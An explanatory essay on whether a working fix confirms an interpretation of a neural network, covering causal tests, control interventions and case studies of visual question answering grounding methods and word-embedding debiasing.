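# Can a successful fix confirm an interpretation of a neural network?

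## What it means to confirm a diagnosis with a fix

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks compute internally and why they produce their outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Engineers choose the training data and procedure but not what each activation will come to represent, which interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards.

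Researchers sometimes interpret a neural network in order to repair it. When the network keeps making the same mistake, they identify a part, a direction in its activations or a pattern of processing as the cause, and change the network accordingly. The claim about the cause is a diagnosis, and the change is a fix. If the mistake disappears, researchers often take the diagnosis as confirmed. A mechanic reasons the same way when a car starts after she replaces the battery and she concludes that the old one was flat. But the car may have started because she also cleaned a corroded terminal. This kind of error is much easier to make with neural networks, because the same parameters serve many behaviours and almost any change has several effects.

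In an invented example, an image classifier reports a boat in photographs of empty lakes. Most boats in its training photographs were on water, so water predicted the label "boat" even though the label is not about water. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. The diagnosis is that a direction in the network's activations responds to water and pushes the output towards "boat". The fix is to subtract that direction, and the false alarms then stop. How strongly this result supports the diagnosis depends on what else could have stopped them.

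### The tools

A saliency map marks the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive. The usual method computes how much the score for "boat" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. For the images of empty lakes, the map might highlight the water. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, point out that such a map does not show how the network processes the highlighted region. Different methods can also produce quite different maps for the same prediction, and some produce maps that barely depend on the network's parameters.

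A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether the photograph contains water. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but not necessarily that later layers use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies water, such as open sky. A powerful probe can even fit noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 95 per cent on water and 90 per cent on random labels, its high accuracy on water is mostly due to its capacity to fit any labels.

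An intervention is any deliberate change to a network's internals, whereas saliency maps and probes are only ways of observing them. Ablation removes a component's contribution, such as by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. A researcher might record the supposed water activation while the network processes an image of a lake, insert it while the network processes an image of a meadow, and see whether the output moves towards "boat".

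Two other tools supply candidates for such experiments. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express the first network's activations as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. A person or a language model labels each feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most. The label "water" would therefore be based on a correlation, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may play no causal role. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations while the network runs. A common way to compute one is to subtract the average activation on examples without a property from the average on examples with it. In the lake case, the same vector can first test the diagnosis and then serve as the fix, which is convenient but makes it easy to confuse the two.

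### Four steps, four claims

Much of the literature on language models follows a template that Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, set out in four steps:

1. Find a candidate location with some heuristic, such as a probe.
2. Run the model on a set of inputs and record its activations.
3. Edit the activations at the candidate location and generate new outputs.
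4. If the behaviour changes as expected, read the change as support for the location.

The weak point is the last step. Wang and Veitch tried the template on truthfulness and found that the best edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as the best edits at the places a probe had picked out. Part of the trouble is that researchers use a working fix to support claims of very different strength:

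- The component can influence the behaviour.
- The network normally uses the component for that behaviour.
- The component caused this failure.
- The fix works by correcting that cause.

Each of these four claims can be true without the next. Subtracting the water direction may lower the "boat" score even if activity along that direction varies too little in ordinary runs to matter. Or the network may normally use water as a sign of boats, while the false alarms on empty lakes come from reflections that resemble hulls. Even if water did cause the false alarms, the fix may have stopped them by making the classifier less likely to report a boat in any image. A working fix alone shows that the edit influences the behaviour at the strength and on the inputs that the researcher tried. The other three claims need further evidence.

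What that evidence would look like follows from what a cause is. In the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues build on the account of the philosopher David Lewis, in which one event depends causally on another if it would have occurred had the other occurred, and would not have occurred had the other not. A component that lies on the causal path from input to output is a mediator. Its indirect effect is the difference between two measurements on the same input:

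*indirect effect = output score in the normal run − output score when the experimenter sets the component to another value*

If the "boat" score on a lake is 0.9 in the normal run and 0.3 when the water direction is set to its value on a meadow, the indirect effect is 0.6. Setting the direction to zero or an average instead might well give a different result, so an effect size means little until the researcher states what replaced the original activation.

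### Tests of necessity, sufficiency, interchange and specificity

Barez and colleagues turn these ideas into four tests. In a necessity test the researcher ablates the component and measures how much of the behaviour goes away:

*necessity = 1 − (score after ablation ÷ normal score)*

Suppose the average "boat" score on empty lakes is 0.80 and drops to 0.20 when the water direction is removed. Necessity is then 0.75. Because ablating anything may do some damage, this figure should be compared with the necessity of random directions of matched size. If removing those lowers the score only to 0.76, their necessity is 0.05 and the contrast is large. Removing random directions is an example of a control intervention, which is a change of the same kind and strength at a place, direction or label not named in the diagnosis.

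In the test of sufficiency, the researcher instead leaves the component alone and replaces everything outside it with reference values, such as those from meadows. If the score is still 0.48, the component alone preserves 0.48 ÷ 0.80, or 60 per cent, of the behaviour. In an interchange test, the researcher swaps the component's activations between two kinds of input and checks whether the output changes to match. Here, the "boat" output should move from the lake to the meadow.

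Specificity is the intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on that behaviour and a list of others. If ablation moves the "boat" score by 0.60, the "bridge" score by 0.10 and the "duck" score by 0.05, specificity is 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 0.8. The choice of comparison behaviours matters, because leaving out those most likely to suffer inflates the result.

Testing necessity helps show whether the network normally uses a component, but the result can mislead in both directions. Mueller and colleagues report that when researchers ablate one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text), other heads sometimes compensate. A network can therefore use a component and show little loss without it. Conversely, a large loss may come from the disruption itself. Sufficiency supports the claim that the component can influence the behaviour, and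 shows how much of the behaviour it can produce, but does not show whether the network ordinarily produces the behaviour that way. Interchange is usually better evidence of normal use than ablation to zero, because the network produced each inserted value on a real input. Specificity is mainly evidence about how the fix works. If a fix changes everything a little, its success on the target is weak evidence for the named cause.

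Running these tests on ordinary inputs can't show that the component caused this particular failure, so the researcher has to work with the failing cases. Lewis's two conditions suggest two experiments. In the first, the researcher runs the network on a lake that triggers a false alarm, but gives the component the value it has on a lake that the network classifies correctly. The error should disappear. In the second, the researcher puts the failing value into the correct run, and the error should appear. To test the claim about how the fix works, the researcher applies the fix but holds the component at its old, faulty value. If the improvement remains, it came from a change elsewhere in the network. This test matters most when the fix is further training, which can alter millions of parameters even though the diagnosis concerns only one direction.

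Explanations rarely pass the four tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit, a set of connected components that supposedly implements a behaviour, is seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. They treat the tests as part of a wider evaluation framework. Besides causal validity, they ask whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it survives a new random seed or a paraphrase of the input, and whether people can understand and use it. Coverage matters for repair because, if water accounts for half of the false alarms, a perfect correction for water should leave the other half. A fix that removes all of them has done something the diagnosis does not explain. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their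 survey offers no principled threshold for any of its measures, so a researcher does best to state before the experiment how large an effect would count.

### How much a working fix should change belief

Without controls, a successful fix may raise confidence in a diagnosis only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.5 before trying the fix. If the diagnosis is true, the fix will work with probability 0.9. If it is false, the fix will still work with probability 0.6, because many changes reduce errors for unrelated reasons. In 100 such projects, 50 with a true diagnosis and 50 with a false one, the fix works in 45 of the projects with a true diagnosis and 30 of those with a false one. Since 45 of the 75 successes have a true diagnosis, a successful fix should raise the researcher's belief from 0.5 to 0.6.

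Suppose next that the researcher also runs control interventions. If the diagnosis is true, the probability that the fix works and the controls fail is 0.8. If the diagnosis is false, the probability is 0.1, because whatever makes the fix work will usually make a control work too. This outcome therefore occurs in 40 projects with a true diagnosis and 5 with a false one, so the researcher's belief in the diagnosis should be 40 ÷ 45, or about 0.89.

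| Result | True diagnosis (of 50) | False diagnosis (of 50) | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix works, no controls | 45 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Fix works, controls fail | 40 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Fix works, a control works too | 5 | 25 | 0.17 |
| Fix fails | 5 | 20 | 0.20 |

As the third row shows, when a fix works but one of its controls does too, the diagnosis is less credible than it was before the experiment, at 0.17 against 0.5. A researcher who skips the controls can't distinguish these projects from the ones where only the fix works, which are at 0.89, and would report 0.6 for all of them.

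How strongly a working fix supports a diagnosis depends mainly on how often the fix would work if the diagnosis were false. That rate can't be determined from the fix itself, and it varies by method. A powerful optimiser that can find a helpful edit at almost any location will often succeed by accident, so its success is less informative than that of a crude edit that rarely helps anywhere. If the rate reached 0.9, the same as for true diagnoses, a working fix would provide no information about whether the diagnosis was true. Belief in the diagnosis after a working fix also depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.2, the working fix alone raises belief to 0.27, and the fix with failed controls raises it to 0.67.

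The calculation also depends on what "false" means. Using random directions as controls makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance would have produced the fix, but it doesn't distinguish a direction for water from one for open sky. The 0.89 therefore applies only to the claim that the controls could have refuted. A researcher who wants the same confidence in a stronger claim needs a control that would succeed if that claim were wrong.

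### Other reasons why a fix can work

The most familiar rival explanation is probably a general side effect. Subtracting a direction may make the classifier less confident overall, and a less confident classifier raises fewer false alarms. Extra training on any new data may have a similar effect. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, training it to look at irrelevant parts of the image helped about as much as training it to look at the right part. Matched controls test this explanation directly. So does counting off-target effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour. If the classifier now also misses real boats, the gain on lakes looks less like a correction.

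When a network has redundant paths, a fix can send a corrective signal along one while the original fault persists on another. The output improves, and the component named in the diagnosis has some influence on it, but the fault remains and can reappear on inputs where the corrective path is inactive. Ablating a component can have a similar result, because the improvement may come from a backup component that was inactive before the ablation. Mueller and colleagues connect this pattern to preemption, a concept from the philosophy of causation. Trying the same kind of fix at other locations helps to detect the problem, as does checking whether the faulty signal still reaches the later layers.

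Interventions can also put a network into an internal state that no real input would produce. Setting an activation to zero, or pushing it far along a steering vector, may give later layers a combination of activations unlike any in training, so their response is weak evidence of how they normally work. Coarser interventions carry more risk, and Mueller and colleagues note that interventions on whole layers often have effects beyond their intended scope. Researchers can reduce the risk by inserting activations recorded from real runs, which is called patching, and by checking that a weaker edit has a proportionately weaker effect. Patching alone does not remove the risk, because two activations that each occur in real runs can still form a combination that no real input would produce.

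Sometimes a fix appears to work because the measurement is flawed. Suppose the researcher uses a probe to find the water direction, removes that direction, and then uses the same probe to check that the network no longer represents water. The check is almost guaranteed to pass, but a different probe and the network's own later layers may still be able to detect water. Any error in the probe affects both the diagnosis and the check. An independent measure avoids this problem, ideally the network's behaviour on photographs that played no part in the diagnosis.

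A false interpretation can pass even a well-controlled test by chance if a researcher tries many candidates and reports only the best. Suppose a researcher tries ten layers, all of them false candidates. If each has an independent 0.1 chance of passing the test with controls, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Barez and colleagues list selective reporting and missing baselines among the field's persistent weaknesses. Researchers can guard against this kind of selection by counting their attempts and testing the winner again on fresh inputs.

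### What interpretability owes its users

Researchers disagree about how much is missing when a fix holds up in practice but nobody is sure why. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work by what people can do with it. They call an insight actionable when it informs a decision that people would not otherwise have made and that serves a goal outside interpretability. They grade such work on two scales, how concretely the researchers specify the action and how well they have validated its benefit.

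This implies comparing interpretability-based fixes with ordinary remedies such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), not only with other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, on which these ordinary remedies often steered language models better than interpretability-based ones did. They also defend exploratory research that has no immediate use, so their standard is meant for setting the field's priorities, not for judging every paper.

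More contentiously, they hold that grounding a finding in real-world action provides evidence that it reflects genuine model behaviour and not an artefact of the analysis. Without controls, that inference supports only the modest increase from 0.5 to 0.6. Under their stricter, detailed criteria, an intervention on the named component should produce the predicted change, the component should explain the behaviour better than alternatives do, unrelated abilities should stay intact, and the finding should carry over to other seeds, inputs and architectures. A fix that met all these criteria would rule out most of the rival explanations above.

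Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with the explanation instead in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They want claims to be falsifiable, meaning a targeted test could prove them wrong; reproducible, meaning the same mechanism appears across runs and when inputs change; and predictive, meaning they yield expectations about cases nobody has examined yet. They think many current claims fall short because intervening on the supposed feature affects several behaviours or works on one input but not a similar one, or because other explanations account for the behaviour equally well. None of the four families of methods they grade (sparse autoencoders, models with built-in human concepts, attention maps and probes) clearly meets all three standards.

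Their example of competing explanations is a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The English doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but the Spanish must, and the model uses the masculine because of a single neuron. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, then "this neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" fit the data equally well, but only the first implies that the model infers gender from profession. Silencing the neuron could change the output under either interpretation, so a successful edit would not show which is correct. Testing a sentence about a male nurse would help, because the neuron should be active if it responds to men but not if it responds to doctors.

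The two camps largely agree on method, though not quite independently, since Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez signed both papers. Both papers call for interventions with predicted results, effects confined to the target, and findings that hold when the setting changes. They differ over what to do with a fix that beats prompting and leaves the model's other abilities intact but is based on a doubtful explanation. Such a fix is already worth having by the standard of practical use, but by the standard of Lee and colleagues the explanation remains unproven, and a researcher should not base the next fix on it. One measure that Barez and colleagues propose, "debugging utility", could reward a false explanation. It is the share of errors that people fix with an explanation minus the share they fix without one, so a false explanation could score well by sending people to a layer where nearly any edit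 helps.

An unexplained fix can be enough for a user when the inputs in use resemble the test inputs, failures are visible and easy to reverse, and someone has measured the side effects. The owner of the boat classifier may need nothing more, because they can keep checking it against new photographs. The mechanism matters when the fix has to support a claim about untested cases. Barez and colleagues name some of these: guarantees beyond the tested inputs, hidden intentions such as deception, and the absence of a capability, which behavioural tests cannot establish because they can only reveal its presence. An unexplained fix is a poor basis for such claims, since it may have removed the visible symptom that would have let someone notice the fault.

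### Estimating an effect while the testing continues

Both views need trustworthy measurements of what an intervention does. In practice, researchers watch their results come in, look harder where something seems wrong, and stop when the results seem clear. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds statistical methods for this way of working. It starts by defining the quantity to estimate, which is the average of a bounded score over a declared population of inputs and a declared population of interventions.

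The declaration matters because whether a simplified network counts as faithful can depend on it. In one experiment, Asiaee compared a network for handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and swapped activations between inputs in both. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed in 99 per cent of trials. At 50 per cent, they agreed in only 69 per cent. The claim that the simplified network is faithful therefore has no single truth value until someone says how severe the swaps are.

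The method then attaches intervals that allow for repeated looks at the data. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of trials in advance. Someone who checks after 100, 500 and 1,000 trials and stops at a favourable moment will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, with at least a 95 per cent probability that all of them contain the true value, so the guarantee holds whenever the researcher stops. Researchers may also sample suspected failures more often, provided that they weight the results so that the average still reflects the original population. When they search over many components, as in choosing the best of ten layers, the simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates.

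The same scheme can be used to compare a fix with its control. Asiaee recommends that researchers who compare two explanations run both on the same inputs and interventions and estimate the difference, which usually varies less than two separate estimates do. For the lake photographs, this difference would be the fall in false alarms after subtracting the water direction minus the fall after subtracting a random direction of equal size. An interval entirely above zero would show that subtracting the water direction reduces false alarms more than subtracting the random one. It would not show that the direction stands for water, or that water caused the false alarms. Asiaee states explicitly that the method estimates a chosen quantity and leaves open whether that quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

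## Visual question answering: training a model to look at the right part of the image

A visual question answering model answers questions about pictures, usually by choosing from a list of a thousand or more candidate answers. Many of these models rely largely on the wording of the question. Given the question "What color are the bananas?", a model may choose "yellow" even if the bananas in the photograph are green. Relying on the wording works well in training, where it often predicts the answer. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) reports that about 40 per cent of questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis".

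An ordinary test set hides the problem, because the same answers are common there too. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore rearranged existing data in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* to break this spurious correlation. They sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped each type by answer, and assigned whole groups at random to training or test. If the "what sport" questions about tennis all end up in training, a model that has learned to answer "tennis" will fail the test. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". Every existing model they tried did much worse on it. UpDn, the model used in most of the later work, scores 62.9 per cent on the standard data and 39.5 per cent on the second version, VQA-CPv2.

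The usual diagnosis is poor visual grounding, which means that the answer does not depend on the part of the image that a person would need to see. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) reported some direct evidence for this in *Taking a HINT*. They ranked image regions by their importance to the model and to people in an earlier experiment, who had sharpened whichever parts of a blurred photograph they needed to answer a question. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1.

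If that is the fault, an obvious fix is to train the model to depend on the regions that people use. Researchers call this training "right for the right reasons". An early version penalised a model for being sensitive to input features that a person had marked as unimportant. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) traces this version to work by Ross and colleagues in 2017.

### How HINT and SCR use human explanations

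UpDn starts with an object detector, which picks out up to 36 regions of the image and describes each with a list of 2,048 numbers. Two similar methods, HINT and SCR, both apply the calculation behind a saliency map to these regions instead of to single pixels:

*sensitivity of an answer to a region = sum, over the numbers describing the region, of the rate at which the answer's score changes with that number*

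HINT, by Selvaraju and colleagues, compares these sensitivities with a human importance score for each region:

*human importance = average sharpening inside the region ÷ (average inside + average outside)*

A region with an average of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside would score 0.75. HINT uses only the order of the scores, because people's scores and the model's sensitivities are not on comparable scales. If people found the bananas more important than the market stall behind them, but the model's sensitivity is 0.1 for the bananas and 0.4 for the stall, the model's order is wrong. HINT then adds the difference of 0.3 to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The loss also includes the usual penalty for wrong answers.

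SCR, by Wu and Mooney, needs only a set of probably relevant objects, not a full ranking. It penalises the model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an object outside the set than to the most influential object inside it. A second penalty applies to wrong answers that score higher than the correct one. In one of their examples, UpDn answered "hot dog" to a question about a man eating a banana, and the banana was the region that most influenced this answer. SCR lowers the sensitivity of "hot dog" to that region relative to the sensitivity of "banana".

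Both methods seemed to work. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a rise in accuracy from 39.5 to 46.7 per cent on VQA-CPv2, and Wu and Mooney reached 49.5 per cent. The gains were 8 and 9 points in a later replication, and are often cited as 8 to 10 in the literature.

Selvaraju and colleagues also had evidence that HINT worked as intended. The correlation with human importance rose from −0.09 to 0.18. When they applied the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights, which determine how much each region contributes to a combined summary of the image, accuracy stayed at 39.4 per cent. They argued that later layers can ignore the summary, whereas sensitivity covers the whole path from region to answer. Both versions used the correct regions, so the comparison could not show whether the correct regions mattered. One result from Wu and Mooney might have raised doubts, because SCR still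 reached 48.5 per cent when they replaced human explanations with nouns taken from the question and answer.

### The same training with the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the missing controls in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They trained HINT and SCR with four kinds of region score. The first was the human score. The second was one minus the human score, so the training favoured regions people had ignored. The third was a random number between 0 and 1 for each region, fixed throughout training, and the fourth was a random number redrawn on every pass through the data. All results are averages over five runs on VQA-CPv2.

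| Region scores | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Comparing HINT with the untreated baseline shows only that some part of the extra training helps, because the two differ in the number of training steps, the added loss and the disturbance to the parameters, as well as in the information about regions. The inverted version keeps everything except that information, which it reverses. If HINT worked by directing the model to the right regions, inverted scores should remove the gain and might well push accuracy below the baseline. Inverted scores are also a stricter control than random scores because they put every pair of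 regions in the opposite order to the human one. Random scores put about half of the pairs in the human order by chance, and that partial agreement might be enough to help.

To test significance, Shrestha and colleagues drew 5,000 subsets of the test questions, averaged accuracy on each subset over the five runs, and compared the conditions with Welch's t-test. Comparisons between the kinds of region score gave p-values of 0.3 or more, while comparing each version with the baseline gave a p-value of practically zero. High p-values don't prove that the kinds of score work equally well, but their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points, compared with a gain of about 8 points over the baseline.

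The researchers also measured overlap, the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. The versions trained on human scores overlapped with the other versions on about 89 to 92 per cent of questions. The researchers took this as a sign that all the versions work in much the same way, but the evidence is weaker than the figures suggest, because the baseline overlapped with the trained models on 81 to 86 per cent. The two random versions overlapped with each other on 97 per cent, so training on human scores seems to have changed which questions the model got right without changing how many.

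The results by type of answer suggest the same. Nearly all of the improvement came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1 per cent to 65.2 with HINT and 70.3 with SCR. Accuracy on counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, stayed between 11 and 14 per cent. But on the remaining questions, SCR reached 48.0 per cent with human scores and 45.1 with random scores, an advantage cancelled by worse results on yes/no questions. The significance tests covered only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether this difference is due to chance.

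### Forgetting the training answers

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that both methods work by regularization, which stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CPv2, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training half and less common in the test half. Anything that weakens the model's preference for "no" will therefore raise its test score, whether or not the model makes better use of the image.

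Training accuracy supports this account. It fell from 84.0 per cent to between 69.6 and 75.9 per cent, but a model that had learned to use the right regions should have kept most of its accuracy on the training photographs. Accuracy also fell on the standard dataset, where common answers stay common in the test, from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent for both methods that use human scores. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a slight rise there, but they had trained on the full dataset, whereas on VQA-CPv2 they had trained only on the questions with human scores.

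If regularization explains the gain, a loss with no information about regions should produce it too. Shrestha and colleagues tried one that pushes the score of every candidate answer towards zero:

*loss = error against the correct answers + λ × error against zero for every answer*

Here λ sets the strength of the second term, which penalises the model even when it is right. This loss raised test accuracy to 48.9 per cent when applied to a fixed 1 per cent of the training questions, above HINT and just below SCR. Accuracy was 48.2 per cent when the loss was applied to all the training questions.

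The human scores did improve grounding somewhat. Shrestha and colleagues found that, with human scores, the region a model was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant to people in 70 per cent of correct answers for HINT and 80 per cent for SCR. Both figures were higher with inverted or random scores. HINT's correlation with human importance was 0.10 with human scores, about 0.05 with random ones and roughly zero with inverted ones, yet test accuracy was the same in all three cases. For SCR, inverted scores produced a higher correlation than human scores, so the method did not reliably have its intended effect on grounding.

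Training HINT with inverted scores is close to applying the fix while leaving the supposed fault unchanged. Grounding stayed about as poor as in the baseline, yet the full gain in accuracy remained. This is strong evidence against the claim that HINT raises accuracy by correcting grounding. It is much weaker evidence against the diagnosis itself, because the collapse on VQA-CP had already shown that models rely on wording, and none of these methods produced a well-grounded model whose accuracy researchers could measure.

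The test set was part of the problem. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues, including all three researchers who reported the negative result, point out that the answer frequencies in VQA-CP's training and test sets are roughly the inverse of each other. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so almost all researchers had used the test set to choose their settings, which favours methods that happen to exploit the reversal. Teney and colleagues tried some deliberately useless methods and found that answers drawn at random, with the training frequencies inverted, could beat the best published results on some types of question.

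### When correct regions beat random ones

In the most direct reply, Ying and colleagues accepted the criticism of earlier methods and built a new one, VisFIS, that passes the random control. It adds four objectives to ordinary training:

- Sufficiency: the model should still answer correctly when the unimportant regions are hidden.
- Uncertainty: it should give all answers similar scores when only unimportant regions are visible.
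- Invariance: its sensitivity to unimportant regions should be close to zero.
- Alignment: its importance scores should match the human ones.

Ying and colleagues chose their settings on separate validation data. They tested on the CLEVR-XAI dataset, which consists of computer-generated scenes with exact region labels, and on GQA and VQA-HAT, which contain ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracy on test questions with shifted answer frequencies. LXMERT is a more powerful model than UpDn.

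| Model and dataset | No region training | VisFIS, correct regions | VisFIS, random regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| UpDn, GQA | 31.8 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| UpDn, VQA-HAT | 28.8 | 31.2 | 27.5 |
| LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI | 73.8 | 74.8 | 71.8 |

VisFIS helps when given correct regions and does harm when given random ones, a pattern that was missing for HINT and SCR. It also raised accuracy by between 0.5 and 3 points on test questions whose answer frequencies had not shifted, which forgetting the common answers would not do. The HINT and SCR losses brought no clear benefit to UpDn on the same data. On CLEVR-XAI they reached 38.0 and 37.3 per cent, while hiding a new random selection of regions each time during training reached 39.1.

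That last figure is also a fairer control for VisFIS than the random column in the table. In the random version of VisFIS, the same regions stay hidden for a given question throughout training. The model must often learn an answer without seeing the object that determines it, which probably encourages it to guess from the wording. Part of the gap between correct and random regions therefore arises because the random control makes the model worse. Against the milder control, VisFIS still gains 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI. The sufficiency objective alone reaches 40.9 per cent with human regions, 1.8 points above the milder control.

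Ying and colleagues also gave random regions to one objective at a time. Random regions for sufficiency removed the entire gain on CLEVR-XAI, and random regions for alignment or uncertainty removed part of it. With random regions for invariance, accuracy was 44.2 per cent, slightly higher than with correct ones. Correct regions therefore matter most when training hides parts of the image and the model has to answer from the rest. HINT and SCR only adjust sensitivities and leave the whole image visible.

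It is less clear how VisFIS improves accuracy. Its average agreement with human importance was lower than the baseline's, with a correlation of 0.23 against 0.29, so the gain cannot come simply from more human-like importance scores. Ying and colleagues think the missing factor is faithfulness, meaning whether an importance score reflects what the model uses. They test faithfulness by hiding or keeping the regions with the highest scores and measuring the change in the model's confidence. When scores were faithful, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5 per cent at the lowest agreement with people to about 90 per cent at the highest, but agreement made little difference when scores were unfaithful. They acknowledge that this relationship may not be causal.

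Another reply is that the earlier experiments did not test grounding fairly. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector had correctly described everything relevant for only 30 per cent of the GQA training questions. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, training the model to rely on that region won't help it answer "cow". Researchers had also labelled regions as relevant by position alone, and more than half of those regions contained the wrong thing.

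Reich and Schultz corrected the descriptions in the training data and tested UpDn on shifted GQA questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. With the original descriptions, VisFIS scored 1.7 points above the baseline and HINT scored 1.1 below it. With corrected descriptions and accurate labels, VisFIS scored 6.3 points above the baseline and HINT 1.6 above. Labelling by position alone reduced VisFIS's gain to 3.9 points. These results suggest that accurate regions matter, but regions matched by position still overlap with the right ones, so they are a less extreme control than random or inverted scores. The benefit was also inconsistent on VQA-HAT, where questions often require common sense and relevant objects are harder to identify.

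In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) examined the test by checking whether each correct answer depended on the relevant objects. On a version of GQA with shifted answer frequencies, UpDn answered 44.6 per cent of questions correctly, but two thirds of those answers were poorly grounded. Accuracy on such a test can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to grounding.

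They built a stricter test by keeping the question and changing the description of the relevant object, for example from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer changed. This resembles an interchange test applied to the input. Correct but poorly grounded answers fell to between 3 and 6 per cent of all questions. UpDn scored 16.3 per cent after ordinary training and 64.4 per cent after training with corrected object descriptions, and nearly all of the additional correct answers were well grounded. The corrections left the answer frequencies in the training data unchanged, so the gain is unlikely to come from forgetting common answers. This result supports the original diagnosis better than HINT or SCR did, although it comes from a simplified setting in which the model receives object names and attributes instead of ordinary image features. A matched control would make the same number of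 changes to irrelevant objects in the training data.

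## Word embeddings and hallucination probes: grading a fix with the tool that found the fault

Shrestha and colleagues measured grounding separately from accuracy, so they could show that HINT left the fault in place. By contrast, an influential attempt to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings relied at its core on a single direction to define the fault, repair it and score the repair.

A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and differences between vectors often correspond to relations between words. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the same arithmetic turns "computer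 programmer" into "homemaker" in an embedding trained on Google News. They worried that a search engine using such vectors would rank John's web page above Mary's for a query about computer science students, even if the pages differed only in the name.

### How hard debiasing works

Their diagnosis was that one direction captures most of the gender bias. To find it, they took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and computed the direction that best accounts for the ten differences. A word's bias is its projection on this direction. Since every vector has length one, the projection equals the cosine of the angle between the word and the direction, and the bias of a whole embedding is an average:

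*direct bias = average, over the gender-neutral words, of |cos(word, gender direction)|*

The average across 327 occupations was 0.08. The projection had some independent support at this stage, because it correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was.

The fix, called hard debiasing, has two steps. Neutralizing removes each gender-neutral word vector's projection on the gender direction and rescales the result to length one. Equalizing adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word is equally far from both. The direct bias is then exactly zero, but this follows from the algebra alone. Removing the projection on a random direction would also have reduced that projection to zero.

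An invented example in two dimensions shows what such a score can miss. Suppose the first coordinate is the gender direction.

| Word | Before | After deleting the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
| captain | (0.6, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| engineer | (0.5, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |

The average size of the first coordinate falls from 0.55 to zero, so every word now has a bias score of zero. But the second coordinate is still negative for "nurse" and "receptionist" and positive for "captain" and "engineer". The nearest neighbour of "nurse" is still "receptionist", and a program can still use the second coordinate to sort the words into the same two groups.

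Besides measuring the projection, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he" before and after debiasing, and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. The share that most workers called stereotypical fell from 19 to 6 per cent. Although the workers' judgments didn't depend on the gender direction, the program's selection of analogies did. It ranked pairs of words by how closely their difference paralleled the difference between "she" and "he", and neutralized words no longer differ along the gender direction. Stereotyped pairs could therefore drop off the list while staying just as stereotyped in other respects.

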